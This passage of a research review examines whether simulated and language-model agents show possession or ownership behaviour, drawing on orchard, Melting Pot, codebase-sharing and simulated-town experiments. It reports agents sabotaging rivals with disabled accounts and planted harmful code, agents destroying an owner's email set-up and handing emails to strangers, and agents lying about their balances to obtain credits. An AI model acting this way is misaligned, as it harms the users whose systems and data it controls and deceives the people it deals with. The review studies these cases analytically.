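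Most of the experiments below are several years old and used programs far simpler than today's agents. They are useful mainly for showing how much possessive behaviour can appear without any idea of property.

### Apples that grow back

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) put twelve agents in a simulated orchard. The orchard is a common-pool resource, meaning that anyone can draw on it and each use depletes it. Each agent learns only from the apples it collects. Whether a picked apple grows back depends on how many apples remain within two squares.

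| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait if nothing else changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Never grows back |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 10 steps |

If an agent strips a patch bare, the patch produces nothing more until the game resets after 1,000 steps. An agent alone in a small orchard learned to harvest sustainably.

When twelve agents trained together, they picked clumsily for roughly the first 900 games, and apples stayed plentiful. By about game 1,500 they picked so well that they emptied the orchard halfway through each game. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as at the start of training, when they had moved at random.

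The agents also had a "time-out beam", which removes any agent it hits for 25 steps. Firing it earns no reward, and an agent that is hit loses only the chance to pick apples. The agents had stopped using the beam early on, but once apples became scarce they learned that removing a rival left more for themselves. They used it more, and the total harvest recovered to slightly above its original level. Sustainability, which Perolat and colleagues measure as the average time at which agents collect their apples, also recovered. (Steady picking through a 1,000-step game gives about 500.) Fewer agents were picking because some were always out of the game, so the recovery owed little to self-restraint. When the researchers disabled the beam, the harvest was much less sustainable.

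In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could use the beam. It learned to control one area and drive the others out. It covered less of the map than they did and collected more apples. It also generally kept a healthy stock of apples in its area, while the other eleven depleted the rest of the orchard.

The difference follows from the reward sum, in which each step of delay multiplies an apple's value by 0.99. Suppose an agent can pick an apple now or wait 20 steps, when a second one will have grown beside it. Two apples in 20 steps are worth 2 × 0.99²⁰, or about 1.64 apples now, so an agent that can keep others out should wait. If others can take the apples and there is only a 30 per cent chance that both will still be there, waiting is worth about 0.49 apples, and the agent should pick at once.

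### A territory held by force

Perolat and colleagues use "owner" as an economist might, to mean an agent with exclusive access to a resource. The agent with the beam comes close to owning its corner of the orchard by that standard, but under the definition used here it only has possession, because nothing suggests that the other eleven agents recognised that it had a right to the area.

The agents could hardly have formed a concept of ownership. Each agent saw itself in blue and all the others in red, so it could not distinguish one rival from another. Its network also responded only to the current view, with no memory of earlier steps. It therefore could not determine who reached a patch first or whether the current occupant took it from another agent. At most, it could learn that entering a place with a red figure nearby tends to end badly.

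The behaviour clearly reaches level 1 on the six-level scale. It may reach level 2, but nobody compared how hard the agent fought to keep its area with how hard it would have fought to gain an identical one. It does not reach level 3, because an agent that stays out to avoid the beam is not giving anything up. Perolat and colleagues recorded how widely the agents ranged and how much they collected, but not whether intruders turned back by themselves or kept returning until the beam hit them.

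The agents' behavior is also evidence against a peaceful convention such as the Bourgeois strategy, which should make fights between holders and newcomers rare. When all twelve agents had the beam, they tagged each other more often as training went on, even when apples were abundant. The researchers estimated that late in training an agent did better with the beam than without it, whatever the others did, although the group's average harvest was highest when seven agents never fired.

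Walls made exclusion easier and incomes less equal. On maps where each region had a single entrance, the first agent to learn how to guard an entrance could take most of the apples for a long time. The other agents eventually caught up if the regions were equally rich, but never did if one region was richer. This looks like an advantage of skill and position, and the losing agents need not have accepted anyone's claim.

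After training, a tester could separate deterrence from respect by stopping all learning and switching off the beam without any visible sign. If the other agents enter the territory and harvest, only the beam was keeping them out. If they stay away, they have at least a habit of avoidance. The tester can then let them learn again, and a habit should fade as agents that stray into the territory find apples and no punishment.

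### Aggressive and tolerant neighbours

Melting Pot is a collection of simulated worlds in which researchers train agents together, then test them with unfamiliar agents and no further learning. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced the collection, which included two worlds called Territory. In these worlds, nine players claim sections of wall by painting them, each in its own colour. Once a section has been painted for 100 steps, it has a 1 per cent chance of rewarding its claimant at each step, so a section held for a whole 1,000-step game yields about nine rewards on average.

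These agents could draw on more information than those in the orchard. They had memory, could tell their neighbours apart, and could see who had claimed what. A claimant also kept receiving rewards from a claim after walking away, which resembles ownership. But any player could paint over the claim, and the rules imposed no penalty for doing so. Players also had a beam that destroyed a wall section after two hits and permanently removed any player it hit. A removed player's claims lapsed.

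In Territory: Rooms, each player starts in a separate room, which suggests an obvious way to divide the map. Agents trained with A3C, a standard learning method, earned an average of 236.3 when they played with each other. When one aggressive stranger joined eight of them, their average fell to 186.4. A single agent among eight aggressors earned 27.3. Agents that earned a lot among familiar neighbours could not necessarily hold their rooms against others.

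Agents in this world had reasons besides fear to stay at home. An invader had to destroy valuable walls on its way in and leave its own room unguarded, so a peaceful division is weak evidence of respect. The agent trained directly against the aggressors did best among them, earning 273.4, more than the A3C agents earned in peace. Leibo and colleagues note that the best strategy there is often to wait for the neighbours to fight and then claim the territory of those removed.

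To produce the aggressors, the researchers rewarded some agents for attacking and trained others alongside them under the ordinary rules. The second group became aggressive too, although attacking earned them nothing directly. Two agents with identical rewards can therefore treat their neighbours' holdings quite differently depending on which agents they trained with, so a tester should try to reproduce any finding with several training groups.

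*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) added a world called Territory: Inside Out, where five players start outside a maze of walls and work their way in. The maze changes every game, so the players have to settle new borders each time instead of memorising them. Depending on the test, trained agents play alongside strangers that are aggressive, do nothing, or claim a moderate area and mostly tolerate the players next to them. Tolerating a stranger of this last kind works well when it joins four trained agents, but a single trained agent among four such strangers can do well by claiming a large territory.

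The second case comes close to testing level 3, because an agent may gain by taking and its neighbours seldom retaliate. But the scoring undermines the test. It counts only what the tested agents earn, so an agent that takes its neighbours' walls can outscore one that leaves them alone. Leibo and colleagues suggest also measuring how the neighbours' earnings change, and that measure would matter more for a study of ownership.

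The test would be cleaner if the tester placed an unclaimed wall and a neighbour's painted wall at equal distances from the agent, with the same income for painting either and the neighbour unable to fight back. If the agent chooses each wall about half the time, it gives no weight to the neighbour's claim. If it reliably chooses the unclaimed wall, it does give the claim weight, and the tester can then raise the income from the neighbour's wall to see how much the agent will give up to leave that wall alone.

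### Trade without weapons

Agents can guard things even when they have no way to hurt each other. In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Garbus and Pollack (2023) trained four agents that gather fruit and greens by day and wait around a campfire at night. Eating both foods together earns ten times the reward of eating one. The agents can drop food and pick it up, but the program contains no rule for trading.

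After very long training, agents in four of five trials formed pairs and began to swap food. Each put some down, waited for its partner to do the same, and then changed places with it. When the researchers took control of one agent and made it cheat, its partner took back the offered food every time, even though a single loss would have reduced its reward by only about 0.5 points and a completed swap earned about 4.5. Garbus and Pollack suggest that such a strong defence makes sense because it gives the partner a reason to keep offering food in return. The researchers were more successful as outsiders, stealing from seven of the eight pairs.

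In the fifth trial, one agent regularly dropped some greens for a second agent before going to trade with a third. When the researchers prevented the gift, the second agent got in the way of the trade and tried to take the food. It had been leaving the others alone in return for payment, as in a protection racket. This restraint doesn't reach level 3 either, but it shows that agents can threaten each other even in a world without weapons.

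### Rules that spread by copying

All of these agents learned to protect their own holdings or trades. Flentge, Polani and Uthmann (2001), in *Modelling the Emergence of Possession Norms using Memes*, instead studied respect for the holdings of others, which they wrote in as a rule. Their agents do not learn from reward. They gather sugar on a grid, burn some of it at every step, have children and die, and they can mark a cell as theirs. The mark does not itself stop others from taking the sugar, so a cell belongs to an agent only if the others leave its sugar alone. What the researchers call possession is therefore closer to ownership as this report defines it.

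An agent may carry one or both of two rules. The possession rule requires it to mark cells and forbids it from collecting sugar from cells that others have marked. The sanction rule requires an agent that also carries the possession rule to fine anyone it sees breaking the possession rule. Children inherit their parents' rules, and neighbours copy rules from each other.

Flentge and colleagues ran each setting 100 times for 2,000 steps. Without the possession rule, populations survived only when agents burned sugar at the lowest rate. When everyone had the rule, populations survived much more often in harsher conditions, because the sugar had time to grow back. An agent with two cells could walk back and forth between them and collect two units each time. But sugar went to waste in marked cells that nobody visited, so at the lowest burning rate the land supported about 150 fewer agents with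 the rule than without it.

However, when half the agents started with the rule, those without it took sugar from marked cells and had more children, so the rule almost always vanished. In most settings, the population then died out.

Fines changed the outcome as long as enforcers lost nothing by imposing them. With a fine of four units, the rule often took over, especially when agents could see farther and so more of them witnessed each theft. When the fine was raised to twelve units and the enforcer lost four units for imposing it, agents that respected marks but left the fining to others did better than the enforcers. The sanction rule declined from the start, and once too few enforcers remained, the possession rule often declined as well. Economists call this a second-order free-rider problem, because everyone benefits from enforcement but each does better by leaving it to others.

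Some forms of enforcement may take less effort. Flentge and colleagues describe a 1998 simulation by Cristiano Castelfranchi, Rosaria Conte and Mario Paolucci in which agents that respected others' food did worse than those that did not. The respectful agents almost caught up when they stopped respecting the food of known cheats and told their neighbours who the cheats were.

The researchers programmed the sugar gatherers to pass up food that others have marked and to punish thefts from third parties, even when this leaves them worse off. The gatherers therefore appear to reach levels 3 and 4, but the simulation doesn't test whether agents can acquire these behaviours. It shows when such rules would last. It also gives some support to the cultural account of ownership, because a copied rule can hold a society together without any instinct behind it.

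### Learning to keep out

Training an agent to guard things is fairly easy because guarding increases its reward. Training it to respect others' possessions is harder. If theft increases reward during training, a successful learner will steal, and if penalties remove that gain, a learner that doesn't steal is only following its reward. Level 3 restraint can therefore be reliably observed only after training, when the penalties are gone and the agent still doesn't steal.

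Developers can also reward considerate behaviour directly. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* tested this in 2026 with a game between a pedestrian and a vehicle. Agents coordinated as people do when they received extra rewards for being predictable and taking the other side into account, but not when they were trained on the task reward alone. The extra rewards explain the improvement, so the result does not show respect emerging by itself.

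*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can learn a rule from other people's reactions. A newcomer enters a simulated place, such as a café, where everybody faces a hidden and deliberately arbitrary rule. Some rules close off an area, and others reserve seats or doors for certain groups. Breaking the rule is always possible, but it brings a visible red cross and a penalty. These rules concern access in general, and ownership would be one special case.

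The researchers trained two types of agent from scratch on each rule for a million steps. One type completed all its tasks when there were no penalties, but its task score fell to 10.7 per cent with penalties for breaking rules and for collisions. The better of the two types finished its task without a violation in 12.7 per cent of tests in the place where it had trained and in 2 per cent of tests in a new one. For rules about closed areas, its success rate was 44.4 per cent in the first place and 8.3 per cent in the new one. It had probably learned which squares to avoid rather than the rule itself, although it was also somewhat worse at the tasks themselves in the new place.

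Language models did better. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3 per cent of tests in the familiar place and 51.3 per cent in a new one, so it had learned something more general. But the models learned mostly from their own penalties and hardly at all from watching others comply. GPT-5.6 Sol held a mistaken belief about one rule through 173 contradicting moves by other agents, and corrected it only after being penalised itself. An agent that learns this way has to take other people's things before it learns that it isn't allowed to.

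NormGym also penalises violations during the tests, so a newcomer that complies may only be avoiding a penalty, and the tests can't establish whether it has reached level 3. The design also rules out level 4, because the newcomer can only move or wait and has no way to object when another agent breaks the rule.

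## Observing agents that share a computer system or a codebase

Language-model agents that share a real computer have more options than the newcomer in NormGym, which could only move or wait. They can message each other, lock each other out, undo damage or give up a claim. They also work for users, so an agent that guards a program may only be protecting its assigned task. Most of the published evidence comes from software projects, where logs record each edit.

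### Three agents and one backend

The maths agents that shut down their neighbours' programs were sharing a directory by mistake. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that deliberately created a similar conflict. Three copies of one Claude model each had their own virtual machine (a simulated computer). A fourth machine ran a Python backend, the part of an application that runs on a server. Anthropic told each agent to rewrite the backend in a different language and did not mention the other two agents. Each episode lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model.

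All the models quickly assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They began to protect their own work and sabotage each other by disabling accounts, stopping programs and planting harmful code. Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended.

| Ending | What happened | Possible meaning for ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Force | One agent shut the others out | Control of the backend, with no sign that the others accepted it |
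| Passivity | All but one agent refused to take part any longer | Deference to the remaining agent, or reluctance to do harm |
| Truce | All the agents agreed to stand down or to settle the matter in some other way | Depends on the terms |
| No settlement | The four hours ran out | No lasting acceptance of anyone's claim |

With Mythos 5, about 118 of the 120 episodes (98 per cent) ended in a truce. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or never settled. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

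These figures don't show that Mythos 5 respects other agents' claims. An endless fight leaves all three agents without a working backend, so even a selfish agent has a reason to settle. In one episode, an agent running on Mythos Preview considered locking the other two out. It noted that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but also worried that continued fighting would make the live system unusable, and neither concern depends on whose backend it is.

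The 98 per cent also includes episodes that were not peaceful. In some runs with the Mythos models, one agent ended the conflict by force, then reversed its actions, and the agents agreed a truce. These reversals are more informative than the total because an agent that has shut out its rivals is free to finish its task, and letting them back in probably makes the task harder. This is close to level 3 on the six-level scale, where an agent leaves alone something that it would gain by taking. However, training against harmful actions could produce the same reversal, whether or not the agent thought that the others had a right to be there.

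In many of the successful truces, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a human to intervene. They had practical control of the backend but left the decision to somebody else. An agent that distinguishes possession from ownership would do this, but so would one that has learned to ask for help when instructions conflict. A tester could distinguish the two by adding a note naming the user who owns the backend. The first kind of agent should then follow that user's order without asking, while the second may still ask.

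*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiments, points out that the researchers assigned the conflicting tasks and gave the agents full administrative access. It argues that these conditions rarely occur together in normal use, so the results show how a conflict can develop but not how often one will. This seems right, although the maths agents fought without contradictory orders. The experiment also doesn't show whether agents respect an existing holder's claim, because all three started together. If Anthropic had started one agent an hour early, it could have checked whether the other two gave way to it.

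### A contest for the codebase

The performance contests between Mythos 5 agents were one form of truce. In the episode Anthropic describes in most detail, the Rust version won, and the agents working in Go and TypeScript conceded the codebase and abandoned the migrations they had been told to carry out.

This was arguably a transfer of ownership. Ownership depends on recognition by others, and the two agents with the most reason to object accepted the winner's control under a rule that all three had agreed on. According to the cultural account of ownership, people create rights over things in much the same way.

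The backend belonged to someone else, and each of the three agents had an order concerning it. Their position was much like that of three friends who each have permission to borrow Anna's bicycle on the same Saturday. The friends can race to decide who rides it, but the winner doesn't become its owner. The losing agents gave up trying to carry out their orders, so "a bargain over instructions" describes the result better than "a transfer of ownership".

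The truce was questionable even as a bargain, because the agents were giving up something their users wanted. The commentary's main objection is that the truce succeeded but two of the three users did not get what they had asked for.

The losers' later behavior would be better evidence. A tester could let the Rust agent finish and leave, then tell the Go agent that its user still wants the migration. If the agents had only agreed on who would go first, the Go agent might reasonably start work. If it regards the Rust agent as the owner, it should ask for permission. The tester could also have the Rust agent hand the backend to a fourth agent that took no part in the contest. If the losers defer to this new agent as well, they are treating control as a transferable right. If they compete for the backend again, their concession applied only to the agent that beat them.

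### Keeping to one's own files

Agents can also avoid conflict by staying out of each other's way. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each group had a forum and a shared codebase. To add work to the main version, an agent opened a pull request, a proposal to merge a set of changes.

Anthropic recorded what fraction of these requests the agents merged and how much they worked in the same files. For each file that an agent worked on, "code sharing" is the proportion that other agents wrote. Anthropic then averages over the agent's files, giving more weight to those in which it wrote a larger proportion. If an agent wrote 90 per cent of one file and 10 per cent of another, its score is

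(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18

A score of zero means that the agent never worked in a file with anyone else.

Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents worked in the same files but coordinated badly. In the 80-agent runs, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively and merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but the typical agent wrote nearly all the code in its files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a fair amount of shared code. Telling the agents to adopt particular roles or take orders from a "CEO" agent made little difference.

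Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents might have started new files out of respect for each other's files, but a simpler explanation is that they were avoiding conflicting edits. Avoiding conflicts helps an agent get its pull requests merged, whoever owns the existing files. The agents gave up nothing by starting new files, and the behaviour does not reach level 3.

The code-sharing score also has a weakness as a measure of ownership. An agent that writes the whole of one file and 5 per cent of each of five files that belong to others scores only 0.19. The score also does not measure whether the agent asked before editing those files. A better test would put an error in agent B's file that stops agent A from finishing its own work. A can ask B to fix the error, fix it without asking, or write a substitute in a new file. If A asks only when the file has an author who is still active, it may be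 treating authorship as a claim to the file. If it always writes a substitute, it is probably just avoiding conflict.

### When the work overlaps

Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, gave pairs of agents tasks in which their work had to overlap. In the contradictory tasks, two users wanted different changes to the same piece of code. A solution that satisfied both users always existed, but combining two separate solutions didn't produce it. When one Opus 4.8 agent received both requests, it satisfied both in 62 per cent of cases. When two agents worked at the same time without knowing about each other, the rate fell to 16 per cent. When they were told that another agent existed, the rate was 26 per cent, but the difference between these two rates could be due to chance.

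In other runs, the agents took turns, and the second agent saw either the current code alone or the code with its edit history. Overwriting rose from 15 per cent of handovers without the history to 30 per cent with it. If agents respected each other's work, the history should have made them more careful. The transcripts show that when agents saw that someone had recently made an edit, they often compared it with their own assignment and replaced it as a failed attempt. Without the history, they sometimes treated the same code as an established part of the program and built on it, which may explain the difference.

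This counts against the idea that agents automatically treat authorship as a claim. But the agents had not been told what the other user wanted, so many may have mistaken finished work for an error. A tester could add a line to the history saying another user needs the edit. If overwriting then falls sharply, ignorance was the main cause. If it stays near 30 per cent, the agents are disregarding a claim they know about.

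Agents that had a second turn restored their own work in 15 per cent of runs without the history and 39 per cent with it. A concept of ownership could explain this, but the history also makes old versions easier to restore, and an agent whose task has been undone has good reason to repeat it even if it has no such concept.

The agents did divide up the code in one condition, where each received the other's request and an instruction to solve both problems together. They assigned an owner to the disputed code in 85 per cent of the conversations about contradictory tasks. Runs with an owner succeeded 61 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for runs without one. Agents may also find it easier to agree on an owner when the task is easier, so assigning one may not explain the whole difference.

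In 15 per cent of the conversations, one agent took on both requests and the other withdrew. This resembles the end of Anthropic's performance contest, except that the remaining agent was trying to satisfy both users. "Owner" here means the agent responsible for an edit. To find out whether it also means that others need the owner's permission, a tester could, after the agreement, give the second agent a new reason to change the code and see whether it contacts the owner first.

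### Reserving tasks with locks

Without a rule for sharing, agents may each take as much as they can. Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that requested access 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. This is competition at level 1, since no place in the queue belonged to anyone.

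Developers often prevent such contests with a lock, which reserves something for one program until that program releases it. When agents lock tasks, they follow a first-possession rule that the developer designed. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes 16 agents that shared a large programming project. Each agent claimed a task by writing a small text file to a common folder, and removed the file after merging its work. If two agents claimed the same task, the system made the second choose another. Anthropic's guide to running several agents together, *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, describes a similar system in which agents claim tasks from a shared list. It also recommends that each agent own a separate piece of the work.

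In Carlini's project, an agent that arrived second had to choose another task, so its compliance is not evidence that it respected the first agent's claim. The locks also covered tasks rather than code. When the agents tried to compile Linux, they all ran into the same error, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini got them working in parallel again by changing the tests so that different agents dealt with errors in different files.

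Copies of one model are particularly likely to collide in this way because they tend to make the same choices. In an early version of Anthropic's game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate line of work the same name. A tester can therefore expect disputes over who came first to arise readily when identical agents start together.

Locks cause other problems if agents can hold them for as long as they like. At Cursor, which makes a coding tool, agents recorded their claims in a shared file and had to lock that file before changing it. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. Some agents tried to take a lock they already held, and others changed the file without taking the lock.

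The agents that changed the file without the lock are better evidence of whether agents respect a rule than the agents in Carlini's project, because they were able to break the rule. In a second account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin concludes that the agents didn't understand what holding a lock meant, and adds that more prompting did not help. The agents also rarely used a tool that would have let them wait for another agent's work. This suggests that they broke the rule more from confusion than from greed.

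An agent may hold a lock too long because it is guarding the resource or because it has forgotten about the lock. To tell which, a tester can wait until the agent has stopped using the resource, then message it that another agent needs it. If the agent had forgotten, it should release the lock at once. If it refuses despite having no further use for the resource, it is guarding it. The tester should also check that the agent knows how to release a lock, since some of Cursor's agents apparently did not.

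Idle locks can waste resources much as marked cells did in Flentge and colleagues' simulation, where the land supported fewer sugar gatherers because sugar went to waste in marked cells that nobody visited. One remedy is to give every claim a time limit, as *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) proposes. In its system, an agent declares what it will change before it starts. It can also list changes it might need to make, but these reserve nothing until it attempts them and the system approves. When a new agent takes over a claim, it gets a higher number than the previous holder, and the system rejects any edit that arrives with an old number.

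Nikolaev distinguishes an "integration conflict", in which finished changes do not fit together, from an "authority conflict", in which two agents claim incompatible rights before either has changed anything. A study of ownership should look for authority conflicts, which may leave no trace in the code.

There is little evidence so far on how well the system works. In a trial with six pairs of tasks, two pairs succeeded when the agents worked without control. All six succeeded when agents had to reserve everything in advance, but only because every pair took turns. Three succeeded with the more flexible version. Four succeeded with plain turn-taking and no claims, so with only six pairs the differences may well be due to chance.

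Expiring claims also differ from ownership in that an agent loses its claim if it stops work for long enough, whereas Anna still owns her bicycle after three months away. An agent that takes over a file after another agent's claim has expired is following the system's rules, so a tester should not record this as disrespect for ownership.

Cursor eventually stopped relying on agents to claim their own work. Planning agents now divide up the project, and each worker completes a task on its own copy of the code. Hartley's objection to first-possession theories applies here too, because responsibility in this system comes mainly from the planners' assignments.

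### Agents that misjudge whose resource it is

Agents also have to work out which person may give orders about a resource. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks in February 2026 trying to make a small group of agents fail. The agents had email accounts, storage and access to a chat service. In this study, an agent's owner is the person who set it up and has administrative control over it, and everyone else is a non-owner.

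In one case, a researcher named Natalie told an agent called Ash a secret and later asked it to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its entire local email set-up after Natalie had approved the idea twice. Ash's owner, Chris, then had to reinstall the set-up, and the email was still on the provider's website. Natalie had a reasonable claim to decide what happened to her secret, but Ash acted as if that claim extended to Chris's email system, which it did not.

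After Ash published an account of the incident, the researchers heard that another agent had put Ash on an "arrests" list for stealing Natalie's password. This resembles third-party enforcement (level 4 on the scale), but Natalie had asked for the deletion herself, so if anyone had reason to complain, it was Chris. The other agent may have picked up the vocabulary of theft without working out who had lost what.

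Other agents let strangers use their owners' resources. Doug and Mira, agents that belonged to a researcher named Andy, ran commands and moved files for people with no authority over them. Both agreed to keep a growing record of their conversations with Natalie. She then sent more than ten emails with large attachments, and the email server stopped working. In a separate case, Ash gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails after the person claimed to be in a hurry.

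Shapira and colleagues suggest that agents lack a "stakeholder model", meaning a consistent idea of whom they serve and what they owe to others. The agents tended to obey whoever spoke most urgently, recently or forcefully. The lack of a stakeholder model would explain the cases above, but the agents may instead have known whose mailbox it was and learned to help everyone. We can't tell from these cases which explanation is correct, because the researchers did not systematically ask the agents who owned each resource before making their requests.

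Two other cases suggest that Ash's own claims depended heavily on what it thought its owner wanted. A researcher named Alex complained that Ash had published his name and pressed it to make amends. Ash agreed to leave the chat server but refused to delete its whole memory file, possibly because it regarded the file as its own. But when someone later opened a new private channel under Chris's name and asked Ash to delete its memory and other configuration files, it did so. Ash had detected the same impersonation in an existing channel by checking the account's permanent identification number.

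Chris also ended the dispute over the chat server with one message. He told Ash, "This is your server", and said that it should remove anyone who wanted Ash gone. Ash had agreed to leave, but now replied that it would stay. It changed its position when the person with authority told it otherwise, which fits deference to an owner better than a claim of its own. Several days later, another researcher asked Ash to enforce a list of bans "as the server owner", and Ash removed several people. The researcher could edit the document that the list came from, so Ash was again using its supposed ownership on behalf of someone with no right to direct it.

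The agents sometimes recognised limits. An agent called Jarvis had the technical access to alter stored emails directly, but it refused despite several arguments from the researcher and would only use the email program's normal interface. The refusal distinguishes what an agent can do from what it is allowed to do, but Jarvis had already shown the same researcher its owner's private emails. Doug refused one of Natalie's requests to move a file, and later warned Mira, which had complied, that the request was suspicious. Doug seems to have been worried about security and did not mention whose file it was.

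These are individual cases from a study designed to find weaknesses. Shapira and colleagues also report attacks that failed, but they did not document every failed attempt, so we can't tell from these cases how often agents make such mistakes. The study also had several people use the same agent, which goes against the advice of OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents. All the agents used models available in early 2026.

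A more systematic test would vary both who makes the request and who owns the resource. Suppose Chris owns an agent's mailbox and Natalie owns one document stored in it. Each separately asks the agent to delete the document and then the mailbox.

| Request | From Chris | From Natalie |
|---|---|---|
| Delete Natalie's document | Check with Natalie | Comply |
| Delete the mailbox | Save Natalie's document, then comply | Refuse |

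An agent that obeys only its owner would delete the document for Chris without checking and refuse to delete it for Natalie. An agent that obeys everyone would comply in all four cases. Before each request, the tester should ask the agent who owns the document and the mailbox, as Kanngiesser and colleagues checked that children remembered who had a toy first. If the agent names the right owners and still deletes the mailbox for Natalie, it can identify the owners but does not act on that information.

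## Observing agent societies with scarce resources

Agents in a simulated society can accumulate resources over many days, whereas agents that share a codebase have work to protect but little wealth to build up. They can also steal resources, give them away, complain about losses and make laws about who gets what. Researchers can see things that a short test would miss, such as whether agents who could rob their neighbours ever pass a law against theft. But the model, the agents' instructions and their past encounters all affect what happens, so their effects are hard to separate.

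### A town with a currency

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five versions of a simulated town for 15 days, each with ten language-model agents. Four versions each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four. The researchers mostly chose cheap, fast models over the companies' best ones. The agents had the same ten roles in every version, kept memories and diaries, and could use more than 120 tools.

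Each agent starts with three compute credits, the town's currency. An agent's energy runs down constantly, and recharging it takes credits. An agent with no energy left dies. Every few days, the agents present their achievements and vote on who deserves new credits. They can also pay each other or steal. A theft takes all the victim's credits, up to ten. The thief has to stand next to the victim, and the victim and anyone nearby learn who did it.

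In the prompts, the researchers told the agents that stealing was illegal and risky and might damage their relationships. *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's web page about the study, also lists hoarding as forbidden. But the founding constitution and the prompts that Akkil and colleagues published do not mention hoarding, and their automatic classifier could not detect it reliably. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether agents obey a rule against hoarding.

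Agents could file a complaint at a police station, but Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) note in *Guardrails Between Agents* that complaints had no effect and no crime was punished. A thief still risked losing income, because its neighbours knew about the theft and voted on how much it received.

The researchers ran each version several times. The overall pattern was consistent, although the numbers varied. The table shows one representative run of each.

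| Version | Agents alive at the end | Crimes of all kinds | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 32 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 12 |
| Grok | 0 | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 15 |

The Grok agents were all dead after about four days. The GPT-5-mini agents died within seven days and committed almost no crimes. They also neglected the legal ways of staying alive, so they probably left their neighbours' credits alone out of passivity rather than respect for property.

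The Claude agents are a better case, because they were active and could have gained by stealing. They show the restraint of level 3 on the six-level scale if judged by behaviour alone. But they had been told that theft was illegal, and a known thief might have lost votes at the next round of grants. None of them died, so they may never have been desperate enough for the rule to be tested.

### Thefts among the other crimes

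The crime totals combine theft with violence and arson. Akkil and colleagues separate these crimes only for the mixed version, where theft made up about a tenth of the total. The table shows the sum of their figures for each model.

| Agents in the mixed version | Thefts | Arson | Other violations, such as punching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Gemini agents | 20 | 55 | 144 |
| Three Grok agents | 1 | 0 | 9 |
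| Two GPT-5-mini agents | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Two Claude agents | 2 | 0 | 1 |

These figures add up to 237 crimes, whereas Emergence AI's web page gives 352 for the mixed version. Neither document explains the difference, so the counts are only a rough guide. Even so, a high crime total is poor evidence about property, because most of the violence transferred nothing to the attacker and arson made a building unusable for everyone. The researchers have released the logs of all five versions, so anyone could count the thefts in the other four.

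One agent, Kade, committed both of the Claude thefts. In the all-Claude version, the agent in Kade's role committed no crimes in 1,826 actions. In the mixed version, a Gemini agent called Flora burned down Kade's home and burned the shared library twice. On day 10, Kade confronted Flora with a list of the fires and then stole from it twice. These were Kade's only crimes in 4,122 actions. Lovely, the other Claude agent, committed none.

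Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift", meaning that an agent's behaviour shifts towards that of the agents around it. Emergence AI goes further, suggesting that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. But Kade stole only from the agent that had burned its home, and no homes were burned in the all-Claude version. Retaliation explains this pattern at least as well as imitation. An agent that had picked up a general habit of stealing would presumably have robbed easier targets too.

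Kade may also have been taking compensation, which would be a claim of entitlement (level 6). To find out, a tester could set the value of the damage at, say, four credits and give the arsonist ten. An agent seeking compensation should take about four and mention the damage, while an agent seeking revenge would have no reason to stop there. The theft tool in this town always took everything up to the limit, so the amount taken could not be used to tell the two motives apart.

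In the Grok version, theft led to an argument about who deserved the credits. On the first day, Flora (here a Grok agent) told another agent, Anchor, that "tax evaders pay first", and stole Anchor's credits five minutes later. Anchor called Flora a thief and demanded double the amount back. Flora's reason had no basis, because the Grok agents never added a tax or anything else to their constitution. One would expect Anchor's demand from an agent that believes it owns the credits, but also from one that just wants them back and has read about thieves.

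Complaints by agents that have lost nothing would be better evidence. In the Gemini version, one agent complained that another, Anvil, had stolen five credits and set a building on fire, and the records confirmed both. If the complainant was not the victim, this would be third-party enforcement (level 4). Another Gemini complaint included the false claim that an agent called Spark had never stolen anything. A researcher who counts complaints should therefore check each one against the records and note who lost the credits.

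### Getting credits without stealing

The Claude agents committed no thefts in their own version, but some got credits by lying. An agent that still had credits would tell its neighbours that it had none and was about to shut down, and ask each of them for one. Akkil and colleagues checked such messages against the record of every agent's balance and confirmed 18 false claims in the Claude version, 7 in the mixed one, 4 in Grok's and 3 in Gemini's.

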